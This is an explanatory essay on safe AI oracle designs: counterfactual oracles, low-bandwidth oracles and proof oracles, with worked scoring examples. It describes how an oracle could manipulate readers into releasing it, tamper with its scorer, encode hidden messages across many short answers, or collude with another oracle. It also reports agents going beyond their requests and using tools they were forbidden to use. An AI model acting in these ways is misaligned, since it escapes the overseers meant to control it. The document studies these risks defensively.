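Christiano and Yudkowsky continued the argument in comments on Arbital's list of open problems. Christiano wanted people to reject plans with huge side effects, so that the system would learn to avoid them. He pointed out that hand-written rules had a poor record in AI compared with learning. Yudkowsky's main worry was that nobody could test which of them was right before a mistake became catastrophic. A system might seem to have learned a concept perfectly in training only because the test problems were like the training problems. He was willing to see people try both approaches.

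Christiano (2016) applied the same reasoning to burritos. If people have a process that can determine, given enough time, whether something is a safe burrito, a system rewarded for passing that test already has an incentive to make something that is definitely a burrito. Designers then don't need to build in conservatism separately. He felt "hopeless" about the case where no such process exists and people just hope the system will extend the concept correctly. He accepted that creating a good enough test would mean solving several big research problems. His approach therefore removes a limit from the design by relying more heavily on the people or procedures that judge the result.

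### Later work on the limits

Taylor and colleagues (2016) turned several of these ideas into questions for machine-learning researchers. They asked how to train a classifier to exclude highly unusual examples, and what penalty would encourage a system to pursue its goals with few side effects. They also asked how to train a system to help its overseer judge its performance accurately, which would make the final verification easier.

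Other researchers looked for better measures of impact. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Victoria Krakovna discussed two she had worked on. Relative reachability penalises a system for making situations harder to reach than they would otherwise have been, and the second concerns the system's ability to carry out future tasks. Measures like these should penalise repainting a car less than crushing it, because somebody can paint the car again. That suits a fallible checker, since the mistakes she misses are more likely to be ones she can correct. But *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, by Schimpf and Fluri, was still setting out the requirements such a method should meet before anyone applied it in the real world.

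By 2026 the same difficulties had appeared in ordinary products. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, described how the programmer Simon Willison asked Anthropic's Fable model to track down a stray scroll bar in a web application. It found the bug, but along the way it opened browsers, wrote its own screenshot tools and started a local web server, none of which he had asked for. This did no harm, but an agent booking a flight with the same persistence might break into the airline's database.

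The argument for a proposed "Genie coefficient" is that major benchmarks measure what AI can do but not whether it does what the user meant. The coefficient would measure the gap between the two, using human judgement of what a reasonable person would have understood. It would separate agents that misread a request from those that understand it but cause damage while carrying it out, and would weight each failure by the harm it could do. It would also count stalling and excessive questions as failures, because an agent could otherwise get a perfect score without doing any work.

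This is still a proposal, and it would test agents on tasks that people can judge afterwards, which is easier than judging a plan beforehand. But Schneier and Raghavan also suggest running the same model with different amounts of freedom to see which restrictions actually control it, which would help to settle how useful the limits are. They mention earlier research in which AI systems under pressure used tools they had been explicitly told not to use, so an instruction to ask first may be much weaker than software that makes the agent wait.

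## The counterfactual oracle: rewarded only when nobody reads the answer

An AI that can gain from its user's reaction has a reason to get around whatever checks the user applies. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) tried to remove that reason with a counterfactual oracle, which can earn a reward only in episodes where nobody reads its answer. An answer that someone does read may still influence them, but the oracle gains nothing from that influence.

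Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper, revised in 2018, makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, escaping from its box would give it the highest possible reward, and at least one answer it could write would get its users to let it out. An ordinary oracle would choose that answer. Designers could prevent this by always switching the oracle off before anyone read its answer, but then it would have no reason to write anything useful. Their solution is to score a few of the answers in secret.

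### Two possible endings

Suppose the ministry asks how many people will die of malaria in the northern province next year. The oracle writes a number, which goes into a sealed store. A random device that the oracle can neither predict nor influence then picks one of two endings.

In most episodes, perhaps 99 in 100, officials read the oracle's prediction only after the system has given the oracle a reward of zero and shut it down. In the rest, an erasure event occurs and nobody ever reads the prediction. In those episodes, a program checks the prediction at the end of the year against the deaths recorded in a source the ministry chose beforehand, and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.

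The oracle must be shut down before anyone reads its answer. By the time an official sees the number, the oracle has received all the reward it will get from the episode, so persuading her to give it internet access would not increase that reward. When it writes its answer, it does not know whether the answer will be read or erased. But it can be rewarded only if the answer is erased, so its best policy is always to answer as if nobody will read it.

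### Why the best answer ignores the reader

Let F be the number of deaths, o the oracle's answer, and I_E an indicator that equals 1 if the erasure event E happens and 0 if it does not. The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o)

S is a proper scoring rule, which is a reward formula under which a forecaster's expected score is highest when it reports its true expectation. A common choice is squared error with a minus sign, −(F − o)². If 800 deaths and 1,200 deaths are equally likely, an answer of 1,000 always misses by 200, for a squared error of 40,000. An answer of 1,200 is exactly right half the time and misses by 400 the other half, so its squared error averages 80,000. In general,

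expected squared error = variance of F + (E(F) − o)²

where E(F) is the expected value of F. The oracle can't do anything about the variance, so it does best by answering E(F), which makes the second term zero.

That reasoning breaks down if the answer can change the number of deaths, and the indicator is there to prevent this. Episodes with a reader contribute nothing to the expected reward, which leaves

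expected reward = P(E) × E[S(F, o) | E]

The bar means "given that". The oracle has no control over P(E), so it has to maximise the expected score in erased episodes. In those episodes nobody reads o, so o cannot affect F, and E(F | E, o) = E(F | E). The best answer is therefore

o = E(F | E)

This is the expected number of deaths if nobody reads the forecast. If the oracle answers 1,000 and officials respond by sending more nets, perhaps only 600 people will die. The forecast is still correct for the case where nobody reads it, and the ministry gets a useful warning.

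The same method works for other questions. Any strictly convex function g gives a proper scoring rule, S = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o), where g′ is the slope of g. The ministry could ask which district will have the most deaths and how likely that is. Then o is the probability the oracle gives, and F is 1 if it names the right district and 0 otherwise. If g(o) = o² and the oracle reports probabilities honestly, naming a district with a 50% chance earns 0.25 on average, while naming one with a 20% chance earns 0.04. The oracle does best by naming the likeliest district and giving its honest probability.

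The choice of formula also affects the oracle's incentive to influence the random device. With the minus sign, the score can never be above zero, and the oracle gets zero whenever people read its answer, so an oracle that could influence the device would prevent erasures. With g(o) = o² for the forecast of deaths, the expected score is positive, and the same oracle would try to cause erasures. The device has to be out of the oracle's reach in both cases.

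### The company experiment

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw a forecast, the companies made profits of 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people did see it, investors and customers reacted, and the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast.

The oracle was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. Its only input was which company the question concerned, and it learned only from erased episodes. Its squared error fell to zero in those episodes but not in the others, because it was forecasting what each company would have made without a published forecast.

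For a company with a base profit of 6, the trained oracle forecasts 6. Once people read that forecast, the profit becomes 4.2 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. To come true after publication, a forecast p would have to satisfy p = 4.2 + 0.6p, which gives p = 10.5.

An oracle that learned from published forecasts would keep raising them. If it forecast 6, the company would make 7.8. If it then forecast 7.8, the company would make about 8.9, and so on until the forecast and the profit were both 10.5. Its record would then look perfect, although its own forecasts would have raised the profit by 75%. The counterfactual oracle's published forecasts are too low by 30% of the base profit for every company that would have made a profit without a published forecast. A ministry that judged the two oracles by their public records would pick the wrong one, so whoever checks a counterfactual oracle has to look at its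 scores in erased episodes.

The experiment shows that erasure can supply training data that the forecasts have not influenced, and that a simple network will learn from that data. It provides very little evidence about manipulation. The network could output only a number, had no information about investors and had no way to escape. Each company also had only one self-confirming forecast, so the network could never select among several futures. Any network trained on profits earned when no forecast was published would have learned the same answers, and a system that could model its readers might behave quite differently.

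### What the ministry still has to check

If the design works as intended, the ministry no longer has to worry that the oracle chose its answer for its effect on officials. But the ministry now relies on a scoring system that officials cannot supervise by reading the answers.

Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, restated the design in machine learning terms. A random subset of questions becomes training data, and their correct answers must come from a process that the oracle's output cannot influence. People may see the question while they establish the correct answer, but they must not see the oracle's answer.

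In the discussion that followed, the AI researcher Alex Turner objected that the oracle might be able to interfere with the physical machine that computes its score. He thought that merely making the machine very hard to hack had the same weakness as boxing, because the designers would still be running a system that was looking for ways to hurt them. Dai suggested that the risk would be much smaller if the answer sat in memory with almost no processing until a program measured its distance from the correct answer.

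That reply is reasonable when the answer is a number of deaths, but weaker for written answers, which are harder to compare. One of Dai's own proposals used a language-processing model to judge how similar two texts were, and he noted that the oracle might write something that attacked the model. The ministry also has to trust its records. If a district has hidden deaths by discouraging testing, an accurate oracle will forecast the lower figure.

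Questions about plans are harder still. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if somebody tries the treatment whenever an answer is erased, because otherwise the scoring program has no result to compare with the forecast.

To get a meaningful forecast of what gene-drive mosquitoes would do, the ministry would have to commit to releasing them in every erased episode, without having seen the forecast. If it asked about 100 risky programmes at a 1% erasure rate, there would be a 63% chance that it had to carry out at least one without seeing its forecast. Officials would therefore have to vet each programme before asking about it. They could limit the release to one island, but the oracle would then forecast only what happens there.

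The design also needs many questions. At a 1% erasure rate, 1,000 scored answers take about 100,000 questions. A ministry that asked 10,000 a year would need ten years, plus the wait for the last results. Raising the rate to 10% would cut the total to 10,000 questions, but officials would lose one answer in ten. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow several questions to share an erasure event, with the oracle receiving the sum of its scores, but this does not change the proportion of answers that officials lose.

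An untrained oracle will give poor answers until it has had enough feedback, and people will read 99% of them. A random answer is very unlikely to be a persuasive plea for release, but it could easily be a bad forecast. The zeros recorded when people read an answer could also disrupt learning. Zero is a perfect score under squared error, so a program that treated these zeros as feedback would learn as if nearly all its answers had been exactly right. It should skip those episodes when learning, as the company experiment did.

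Developers could save time by first training the oracle on historical records from years when no oracle existed to influence events. They would then use erasures to keep it up to date. Dai considers this continual learning essential to the design because it lets the oracle adjust when the world changes, but he warns that the oracle might perform very badly until it has adjusted.

### Repeated questions and rival oracles

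After an erasure, officials have no forecast and will be tempted to ask again, which Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid. If the first oracle expects people to ask a second oracle the same question, it will predict what happens after they read the second oracle's answer, instead of what happens when nobody reads a forecast.

Rubi and Johannes point out in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that people could break this rule without noticing, by rephrasing a question or dividing it into parts. The ministry might ask about all malaria deaths in the north in January and about child deaths there in February. If the first answer is erased but officials read the second and send nets, they change the death count used to score the first. Using one erasure event for all related questions would help if officials could tell which questions were related.

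They cannot do the same for somebody else's oracles. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle answers as if nobody will read its own forecast but people will read the other's, so it has to predict a world that contains the other forecast. The only stable pair of answers is one that comes true when people read it.

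The company experiment's formula shows how much difference this makes. The table uses a base profit of 6 and a 1% erasure rate, and assumes that investors react the same way to any forecast they see. When two oracles have separate erasures, each is equally good at predicting the other.

| Arrangement | Forecast | Profit once people read it |
|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual oracle, with no second try | 6 | 7.8 |
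| People ask a second oracle, once, after an erasure | 7.8 | 8.9 |
| Two oracles with separate erasures | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| An oracle that learns from published forecasts | 10.5 | 10.5 |

With two oracles, nearly all the protection is gone, even though each follows the design exactly. A participant in the discussion with Dai suggested that the owners could use the same random device, so that all their oracles' answers would go unread at the same time. The two oracles in the table would then both output 6. But rival companies would have to agree to go without forecasts on the same days, and each would gain by cheating.

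One could also ask about a world in which the oracle does not exist. Rubi and Johannes object that people in that world would want the answer too, and might build an oracle to get it. If the question instead concerns a world where nobody can build oracles, the answers may have little to do with the real world. Nobody knows how to train an oracle to answer that question either, because there are no episodes from such a world to score.

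They find it more promising to replace the oracle's forecast with one from a much simpler system that gives fixed probabilities. For example, the ministry could ask how many people would die if its officials had read a forecast equal to last year's figure. In erased episodes, it could show them that forecast. The oracle's answer would then describe a world close to the real one, and the oracle still could not influence the outcome it was forecasting.

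### Whether training produces the intended oracle

The mathematics describes an oracle that aims only to maximize its reward for the current question, which is what Armstrong and O'Rourke mean by an episodic reward. Training rewards accurate forecasts in erased episodes, but that does not guarantee that the trained system will pursue nothing else.

Rubi and Johannes want an oracle that is "consequence-blind", meaning that it ignores every effect of its own answer when choosing what to say. But many different systems would get the same scores in training. One might report its honest estimate. Another might optimise its accuracy over its whole lifetime, and forecast honestly in training because it has no opportunity to do anything better. The second system would try to bring about a rapid stream of easy questions if its goal were to maximise the number of correct answers, and would have an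 incentive to stop people asking questions if its goal were to minimise total error.

Erasure offers little protection against an oracle with plans beyond the current episode. If 1% of answers are erased, a manipulative answer has a 99% chance of reaching a reader and only a 1% chance of earning the oracle a bad score, so the oracle might still try to manipulate the reader.

Dai quotes Christiano's counterargument that if the oracle cannot predict which episodes will count as training, there can be no noticeable difference between the answers people score and the answers people read. An oracle that behaves well on the scored answers must also behave well on the ones people read. This is an advantage over testing an oracle on old outbreaks, which it might recognise as a test. But like Armstrong's random spot checks, erasure would probably miss a single manipulative answer.

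Dai and several others disagreed about how likely such an oracle is. Dai argued that repeatedly adjusting a network to reduce its error on the current question should remove any tendency to sacrifice that question for later ones. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, thought that planning ahead might come naturally to a system whose answers affect its future, even if nothing in training rewarded it. Another participant described a training method that would reward planning ahead. The method scrambles a network after every failure and leaves it alone after every success, so the network that survives longest will be one that arranges its own future successes.

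The discussion also changed Dai's mind about the scoring problem. He had hoped to train an oracle that tried to reduce the true distance between its answer and the correct one, not the distance the scoring machine reported. The two kinds of oracle would behave identically until one had a chance to hack the machine, so nobody could tell them apart by their scores alone. He then realised that even the kind he wanted might try to change the correct answer, for example by breaking out and altering the world to match its forecast. People need an oracle that behaves as though it had no influence on the result even when it does, which he called "a rather unnatural kind of agent". He also thought Armstrong and O'Rourke were wrong or misleading to conclude that their designs were safe.

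That criticism seems fair to the paper's conclusion, though less fair to its mathematics. The proof that the oracle should answer E(F | E) is sound for a system that maximises R and cannot reach the scorer or the random device. But the paper mostly assumes that developers can train such a system.

Rubi and Johannes would prefer an oracle that did not know anyone would read its answers, which would be safer than one that fully understands the real world and earns its reward in erased episodes. But developers would have to remove that knowledge or keep it out of the training data, and a clever oracle might still infer it from something as simple as the fact that machines can make predictions. They consider it plausible that training usually produces an oracle concerned only with the current question, but they know of no way to guarantee this or test for it.

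### Looking for questions worth asking

In his 2019 *Contest*, Armstrong tried to find out how much useful work people could get from an oracle under these restrictions. The contest offered $350 for the best question to a counterfactual oracle, $350 for the best question to an oracle that picks from a short list, and $300 for other interesting ideas. Entrants had to say how long each episode would last and how the system would calculate the reward by the end of it.

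His own example was a donor choosing among a million AI safety projects. The donor promises that if an erasure happens, it will pick two teams at random, fund both for a year and compare them. It then asks the oracle which team would most consistently beat a randomly chosen rival. This gives the donor something to measure, but useful feedback would be extremely rare if the system could score the oracle only when the draw included the team it had named first. At a 1% erasure rate, the chance that an erasure happened and that team was drawn first would be 1 in 100 million. With a shortlist of 20 malaria programmes, it would be 1 in 2,000.

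In one of his entries, Dai, who won the counterfactual prize, has the oracle predict the best posts on an AI safety forum over some future period. In erased episodes, researchers write and rank their posts as usual, and a program compares them with the prediction. In the other episodes, the researchers can read the prediction straight away, which gives them something like their own future work. Another entry has the oracle predict what a committee of people would recommend doing next, and a machine then does it. The committee could ask for forecasts of several possible actions before choosing one, so a series of separate questions would together function as an agent.

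Hubinger proposed that in an erased episode a person should answer the question with the oracle's help on smaller questions, and a program should compare her answer with the oracle's. Dai worried that the oracle might answer the smaller questions in a way that made her final answer easier to predict. Hubinger said that the scheme gave no assurance about what the trained oracle would be trying to do.

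A contributor called cousin_it suggested asking for the most useful message that people would send back to themselves after a week of the oracle's silence. He then found a serious flaw. If each week's message can pass on the next week's, the messages form a chain that reaches far into the future, and a hostile AI arising at the far end could write them. One suggested precaution was to stop using an oracle that forecasts N days ahead for N days after any erasure. The oracle's owners could buy "erasure insurance" to compensate customers left without answers.

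Armstrong (2020), in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, gave cousin_it $150 for finding the flaw. He judged that the best questions used a counterfactual oracle to speed up difficult human work, by asking what people would have achieved if they had done the work themselves.

For the ministry, this may be the most practical way to get a plan. It could ask what malaria programme its own experts would write if they spent a year on it. In one case in a hundred, the experts would have to spend that year. In the rest, officials would get an answer at once and could vet it much as they would vet a colleague's proposal. The oracle's score would depend on how closely it matched the experts, so the search would not favour plans whose faults officials miss. But the oracle would reproduce any mistakes the experts usually make. Dai also worries that an oracle that cannot predict people exactly might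 instead predict someone human-like whose values are not human.

### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

The counterfactual oracle avoids self-fulfilling forecasts by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer. But officials often want to know what will happen after they read it, and an oracle that tries to predict this has problems with its own scoring rule.

In a hypothetical vaccine programme that depends on donors, the chance of success is 30% plus half the chance an oracle announces, so a forecast of 60% would be exactly right. If nobody announces anything, the chance is 50%. A counterfactual oracle would therefore forecast 50%, and publishing that forecast would make the true chance 55%. An oracle that minimised its expected squared error on published forecasts would instead say 100%. The programme would then have an 80% chance of success, and the oracle's expected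 squared error would be 0.20, compared with 0.24 for the accurate forecast of 60%. Exaggerating makes the outcome more certain, which reduces the expected error by more than misstating the probability increases it.

A different scoring rule can reduce the exaggeration. With g(o) = e^(20o), the forecast that scores best in this example is 65%, and the true chance is 62.5%. For yes-or-no questions, designers can make the gap between forecast and true chance as small as they like if they know a limit on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. With more than two possible outcomes, no scoring rule can guarantee this.

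Some questions also have several accurate answers. Rubi and Johannes describe a case in which forecasting an 80% chance of an event would make it 80% likely, and forecasting 30% would make it 30% likely. An oracle that maximised its expected score would choose 80%, because the outcome would then be easier to predict. An oracle that only reported its honest estimate would have no preference, but something would still have to determine which answer it gave. Rubi and Johannes suspect that training is more likely to produce honest reporting, since it takes less calculation.

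They also offer some reassurance. People who read that they will do something and suffer for it will usually do something else, so the forecasts that come true should tend to look acceptable to their readers. This reasoning fails when people can't see that their own actions cause the harm, or when each person does better by joining in. Investors who read that a share will crash may all sell, even though they would be better off if nobody did.

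An acceptable forecast can also be an unusual one. *Predicting perverse donors* warns that a predictor could push people into "exotic corners", meaning strategies they would never have considered without its forecast. Whether this happens depends on how self-confirming the unusual forecasts are compared with ordinary ones, and on whether the predictor can find them.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, accepts that forecasts influence people, since that is why anyone consults an oracle. He thinks the danger lies in choosing between several forecasts that would each come true, because any rule for choosing gives the system a way to steer events. He proposes that the oracle report a set of values, so that it does not have to choose. In Rubi and Johannes's example, officials who received a set covering both 30% and 80% would learn that the result depended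 on which forecast people came to believe, but they would still have to decide whether to publish the set.

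## The low-bandwidth oracle: choosing from a short list of approved answers

The low-bandwidth oracle, the second design in Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper, can only choose from a list of answers that people judged safe before asking the question. People read every answer it gives, and its reward depends on what happens next. A counterfactual oracle can write anything, because it gets no reward for the answers people read.

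The ministry's list might contain 32 malaria programmes. Officials would study all 32, replace any they were unwilling to carry out, and only then ask the oracle which would save the most lives. They finish vetting before the oracle answers, so it can't persuade them with an argument or hide a fault in a long document.

A short list also gives an oracle fewer chances to pick a harmful programme that the checker missed. In the earlier example, 1 programme in 1,000 was harmful and officials missed 1% of the harmful ones. At those rates, a list of 32 programmes written by people has about a 0.03% chance of including a harmful one that officials approved, so an oracle selecting for harm would usually have no harmful programme to choose. The chance rises to about 1% for a list of 1,000 programmes and nearly 10% for 10,000. These figures would not apply if an AI planner wrote the list, because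 the planner might have searched for programmes whose faults officials miss.

In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano (2010) had already given the reason for keeping the choice small. He argued that when people can consider everything an AI might say, they can be fairly sure it won't think of something clever. He was discussing an even narrower channel, a filter that reports only whether the AI succeeded.

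### Rewarding a choice from 32 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke use the stock market to show how the reward could work. The list L contains companies, and the question is which one's shares will perform best over the next week. The oracle names a company, people act on the answer, and at the end of the week they rank all the companies. The reward is

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

Here |L| is the number of companies on the list, and r(o) is the final rank of the company the oracle named, where 1 is the best. With 32 companies, the rewards run from 1 down to 0.

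| Final rank of the chosen company | Reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 31/31 = 1 |
| 2 | 30/31 ≈ 0.97 |
| 8 | 24/31 ≈ 0.77 |
| 17 | 15/31 ≈ 0.48 |
| 32 | 0/31 = 0 |

An oracle that picked at random would average 0.5.

This formula doesn't quite reward the oracle for answering the question. A company with a 40% chance of coming first and a 60% chance of coming last has an expected reward of 0.4, while one that is certain to come fifth has a reward of 0.87. The oracle would name the fifth-place company, even though it has no chance of coming first. If people want the most likely winner, they should set the reward to 1 if the named company comes first and 0 otherwise.

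The ministry would not have to define a good malaria programme in advance. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest that a sufficiently intelligent oracle could work out what its users want, so the users could promise to judge the result when they saw it. But the oracle would then be trying to predict and satisfy that later judgement, including any mistakes in it.

### Why the reward has to end with the question

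The reward must also be episodic, as it is for the counterfactual oracle. An oracle that maximized its total reward over many questions might give a series of answers that were each safe on their own but together led to its release.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, mathematically models a related danger. An adviser can only talk, but people follow its advice in some fraction of their decisions, and its messages can increase that fraction. It earns approval in every round, and the more people rely on it, the more they approve of it.

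In Oberman's smallest example, a message that builds reliance is slightly less helpful than the best answer, which immediately reduces the adviser's approval by 0.1. If people start with no reliance, the message adds 0.01 to the approval in every later round. The adviser values each round 5% less than the one before. In a 15-round session, sending the message at the start adds about 0.097 in later rounds, which is less than the initial reduction. In a 16-round session it adds about 0.102, so the adviser starts building reliance.

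Oberman chose these numbers for illustration, so they don't establish 15 questions as a safe limit. His adviser also earns approval instead of a reward for accuracy. But the example shows why shortening the session can work when inspecting the messages doesn't. A message can make people rely more on the adviser even if it recommends what they would have done anyway. Officials who judged each item on an approved list by its effect on one decision would find nothing wrong with that message.

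A short session removes the adviser's reason to build reliance, but it doesn't reverse decisions people have already made. It also helps less if people still trust the adviser when the next session begins. The ministry's officials will remember earlier sessions even if the ministry erases the oracle's memory between questions.

### Safe halves can make an unsafe whole

A choice from 32 answers can carry at most five bits of information, because 2⁵ = 32. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) uses the same arithmetic to limit how much an agent built on a language model can leak. A filter converts whatever the model writes into one of a fixed set of outputs, so a single message can carry at most as many bits as the base-2 logarithm of the number of outputs. The limit applies to each message, so ten messages can carry ten times as much.

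Armstrong and O'Rourke consider users who are confident that any five-bit message is safe but whose question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. The users might ask one oracle for the first five bits and a second oracle for the last five. Each oracle can send only 32 different messages, but together they can send 32 × 32 = 1,024, and nobody has approved the combinations. If one combination would persuade its readers to release both oracles, each oracle could send its half of that message.

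Approved plans can combine badly in the same way. The ministry might ask one oracle where to move its spraying teams and another where to move its nets. Moving the teams out of the northern province is acceptable because people there still have nets, and moving the nets is acceptable because the teams will still spray. If the oracles recommend both moves, the north has no protection.

Officials could vet the combinations instead, but the number grows quickly. The table assumes that someone reads one combination a minute, day and night.

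| Five-bit answers combined | Possible combinations | Time to read them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 32 minutes |
| 2 | 1,024 | 17 hours |
| 3 | 32,768 | 23 days |
| 4 | 1,048,576 | 2 years |

The paper's remedy is for the users to run the first oracle, verify that it has given half of the correct answer, reward it and shut it down before they run the second. If they can't verify the first half without the second, the oracles could collude.

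Choosing from a short list works for some technical questions. One oracle could pick a compound from a list of 32, a laboratory could confirm that it kills mosquitoes, and a second oracle could pick one of 32 ways to apply it. But the users are then checking the oracle's output, which the approved list was supposed to make unnecessary.

Checking an oracle's answer sometimes takes most of the work of solving the problem. If one of 1,024 districts has an unreported outbreak, the first oracle could name one of 32 provinces and the second could name a district within it. But to confirm the province, a team would have to find the outbreak, and it would then no longer need the second oracle.

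Most plans are even harder to divide, because nobody can tell whether moving the spraying teams belongs in a good programme without seeing the rest of it. Plans are also long. English text carries roughly one bit per character after accounting for its predictability, so a programme of 2,000 characters would take about 400 five-bit answers. If the ministry needed a week to verify each answer, it would take nearly eight years to get the whole programme.

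### Questions whose answers change the result

Because people always hear a low-bandwidth oracle's answer, it can affect the outcome that determines the oracle's reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are "top answer preserving". They add a blank answer, ∅, to the list, to represent the oracle saying nothing. The condition is

argmax E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = argmax E(R(o′))

The answer that would score best if the oracle stayed silent must also score best when people hear it. The oracle then gives the same answer as a counterfactual oracle would, and the ministry doesn't have to discard any answers.

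For example, one company's shares might rise 10% whether or not the oracle names it. A smaller company's shares might rise 4% if the oracle says nothing but 15% if it names the company, because investors rush to buy. The first company is the better choice if the oracle stays silent, but the oracle earns more by naming the second. If being named added five percentage points to either company's rise, the first would remain the better choice and the question would be acceptable. In a sample question for his *Contest*, Armstrong had the user invest discreetly in the chosen company, which would also keep the answer's effect small.

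Some questions have no correct answer because people act on the answer they get. Suppose the ministry asks which of two districts will have more malaria deaths and sends extra nets to the one the oracle names. The first district would have 1,000 deaths, or 600 with the nets. The second would have 800 either way, because its roads are too bad for the nets to arrive in time. Whichever district the oracle names, the other will have more deaths.

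Armstrong and O'Rourke think the worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely result likely just by announcing it, and so determine the outcome instead of predicting it.

### Comparing the choice with one picked at random

If a funder asks the oracle which research project is most likely to succeed and funds only that one, it has nothing to compare the results with. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a project chosen at random from the same list, and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out than the random one. The judges can use any standard, including a purely subjective one.

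Armstrong's *Contest* also describes a simpler version, in which the funder pays for the oracle's choice and one random rival, and rewards the oracle if judges prefer its choice after a year. On average, this gives the oracle the same reward as ranking the whole list. For example, the third-best of 32 projects beats 29 of the other 31, so it wins with probability 29/31, which equals the ranking formula's reward for third place. The oracle therefore has the same incentive, but the funder pays for only two projects instead of 32. The funder also gets feedback every time it asks, unlike the owner of a counterfactual oracle.

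The judges know which project the oracle chose, though, and may favour it. One entrant in the *Contest* proposed a way to prevent this. The oracle ranks a million possible experiments, and a program picks three at random without revealing their ranks. People carry out those three and experts rank them, and the oracle gets a positive score only if its order matches theirs. People then see the names of the oracle's top ten, in random order. This makes the judging fairer, but the output is no longer low-bandwidth, because a choice of ten experiments from a million carries about 178 bits.

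Blind judges can still make mistakes. Another entrant wanted an oracle to pick the most important paragraph in an AI safety proposal, but conceded that judging the oracle by researchers' progress would reward apparent insight, which may not be real.

### Using the oracle to direct the checkers

In *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, Armstrong split the prize for the best low-bandwidth question between Dai and another contributor, William_S. William_S's entry is directly about plan checking. People write a plan for building a safe AI and list possible lines of criticism. The oracle picks one, and people pick another at random. They spend a fixed time thinking about both and reward the oracle if its choice proves more useful, with the largest reward for exposing a fatal flaw.

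The ministry could use the same method on a malaria programme that its own staff had written. An honest oracle would save them a lot of time by pointing to the weakest part. A dishonest one couldn't change the programme, but it could point to a real but minor fault, and they might then assume there was nothing worse. The randomly chosen criticism gives a little protection against this, since it will occasionally be the one that matters.

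Dai's winning entry proposes asking the oracle where the police would find evidence of the most serious crime that somebody is committing or planning. The oracle gives a location on Earth and a place to look, such as a basement or a browser history. The police search there and reward the oracle according to how serious their findings are.

If each location were a square of land ten metres across, the list would have about 1.5 trillion entries. Nobody could approve them one by one, so people would have to approve the general form of the answer and assume that any place the oracle might name is safe to search. That may be reasonable when the answer is a basement. A list of every possible sequence of DNA letters also has a simple form, but approving that form would not show which sequences were dangerous.

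### How short a message has to be

Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a way to build the list without writing out the answers. The users estimate K, the length of the shortest message that could do harm, and allow anything shorter. The oracle could then give answers nobody had thought of, but no one knows how to estimate K. With 26 letters and a space, there are more than 500,000 possible messages of four characters and about 200 trillion of ten. The danger also depends on the question. "Yes" is harmless if the question is whether a net has holes in it, but it could be disastrous if the question is whether the ministry should release the gene drive.

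One entrant in the *Contest* proposed asking the oracle how few bits a malevolent AI would need to inflict significant harm. The answer might be useful if the oracle were trustworthy, but an untrustworthy oracle would have a strong incentive to overstate the number so that people allowed it longer messages.

In 2012, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered limiting an oracle's output to "yes", "no" or "undetermined". One such word seems unlikely to persuade anyone to release an AI, but the limit applies to each answer, and people will ask many questions. Three answers have 27 possible combinations, enough to encode any letter of the alphabet or a space, so the answers to 1,000 questions could carry a hidden message of 333 characters. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also worried that an oracle could talk its operators into giving it more power. That risk remains, and the oracle might not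 need a hidden message if a long run of correct one-word answers had taught its operators to trust it.

Throttling also makes the oracle much less useful, because people have to think of every answer it can give. It can tell the ministry whether a programme will work, but the ministry has to propose it. If all 32 programmes are poor, the oracle still earns the full reward for naming the least bad one, and officials might take its choice as a recommendation. Adding "do nothing" to the list would let the oracle reject every programme, but it still couldn't suggest a better one.

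### Steering with a single bit

A short list sets a firm limit on how much harm the oracle's choice can add. If picking at random from a list of n answers would carry a 1% risk of disaster, the worst possible oracle can raise the risk to at most n%, which is 2% for two answers and 32% for 32. This holds however much the oracle knows, provided it can affect events only through its choice. Each extra bit of output doubles the limit. If two oracles' answers can combine in 1,024 ways, the limit exceeds 100% and offers no protection.

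The limit is also useless if the list already contains a dangerous answer. Suppose officials approve two policies, a large programme of nets and the release of a gene drive, without realising that one of them will end in disaster. A coin toss would give them an even chance of avoiding it. An oracle that knew which policy was bad could make the disaster certain with a single bit, even though both possible answers had passed the officials' vetting.

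Dai submitted a general version of this kind of question to the *Contest*. People write a list of actions, the oracle picks the best one, they carry it out, and judges later reward the oracle according to the consequences. A commenter pointed out that if a hostile AI was about to arise and one of the listed actions would stop it, the oracle might instead recommend an action that let the hostile AI win, because the hostile AI could then give it the maximum reward.

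## The proof oracle: answers checked by a machine

A hostile oracle can do great damage with one bit if people let it choose between two policies. Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* is an imagined conversation, written by Yudkowsky, that works towards a design that leaves the oracle almost nothing to choose. Alice thinks an AI that only answers questions is obviously safe, and Bob keeps finding ways for it to do harm. She proposes putting it in a sealed chamber on the Moon with a single radio link, and he replies that it can still manipulate whoever reads its messages. She then limits its answers to a few bits and suggests asking which of two policies is better for escaping the danger from AI. Bob objects that the oracle could pick the policy that helps a future hostile AI.

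In Alice's last version, the oracle may only output proofs of theorems that people chose beforehand. A simple verifier program checks each proof and returns 1 if it is valid or 0 if it is not. Thermite then destroys the verifier, so nobody ever reads the proof. Bob agrees that this system "might actually work" but calls it useless.

### How a small program can check a proof it could never find

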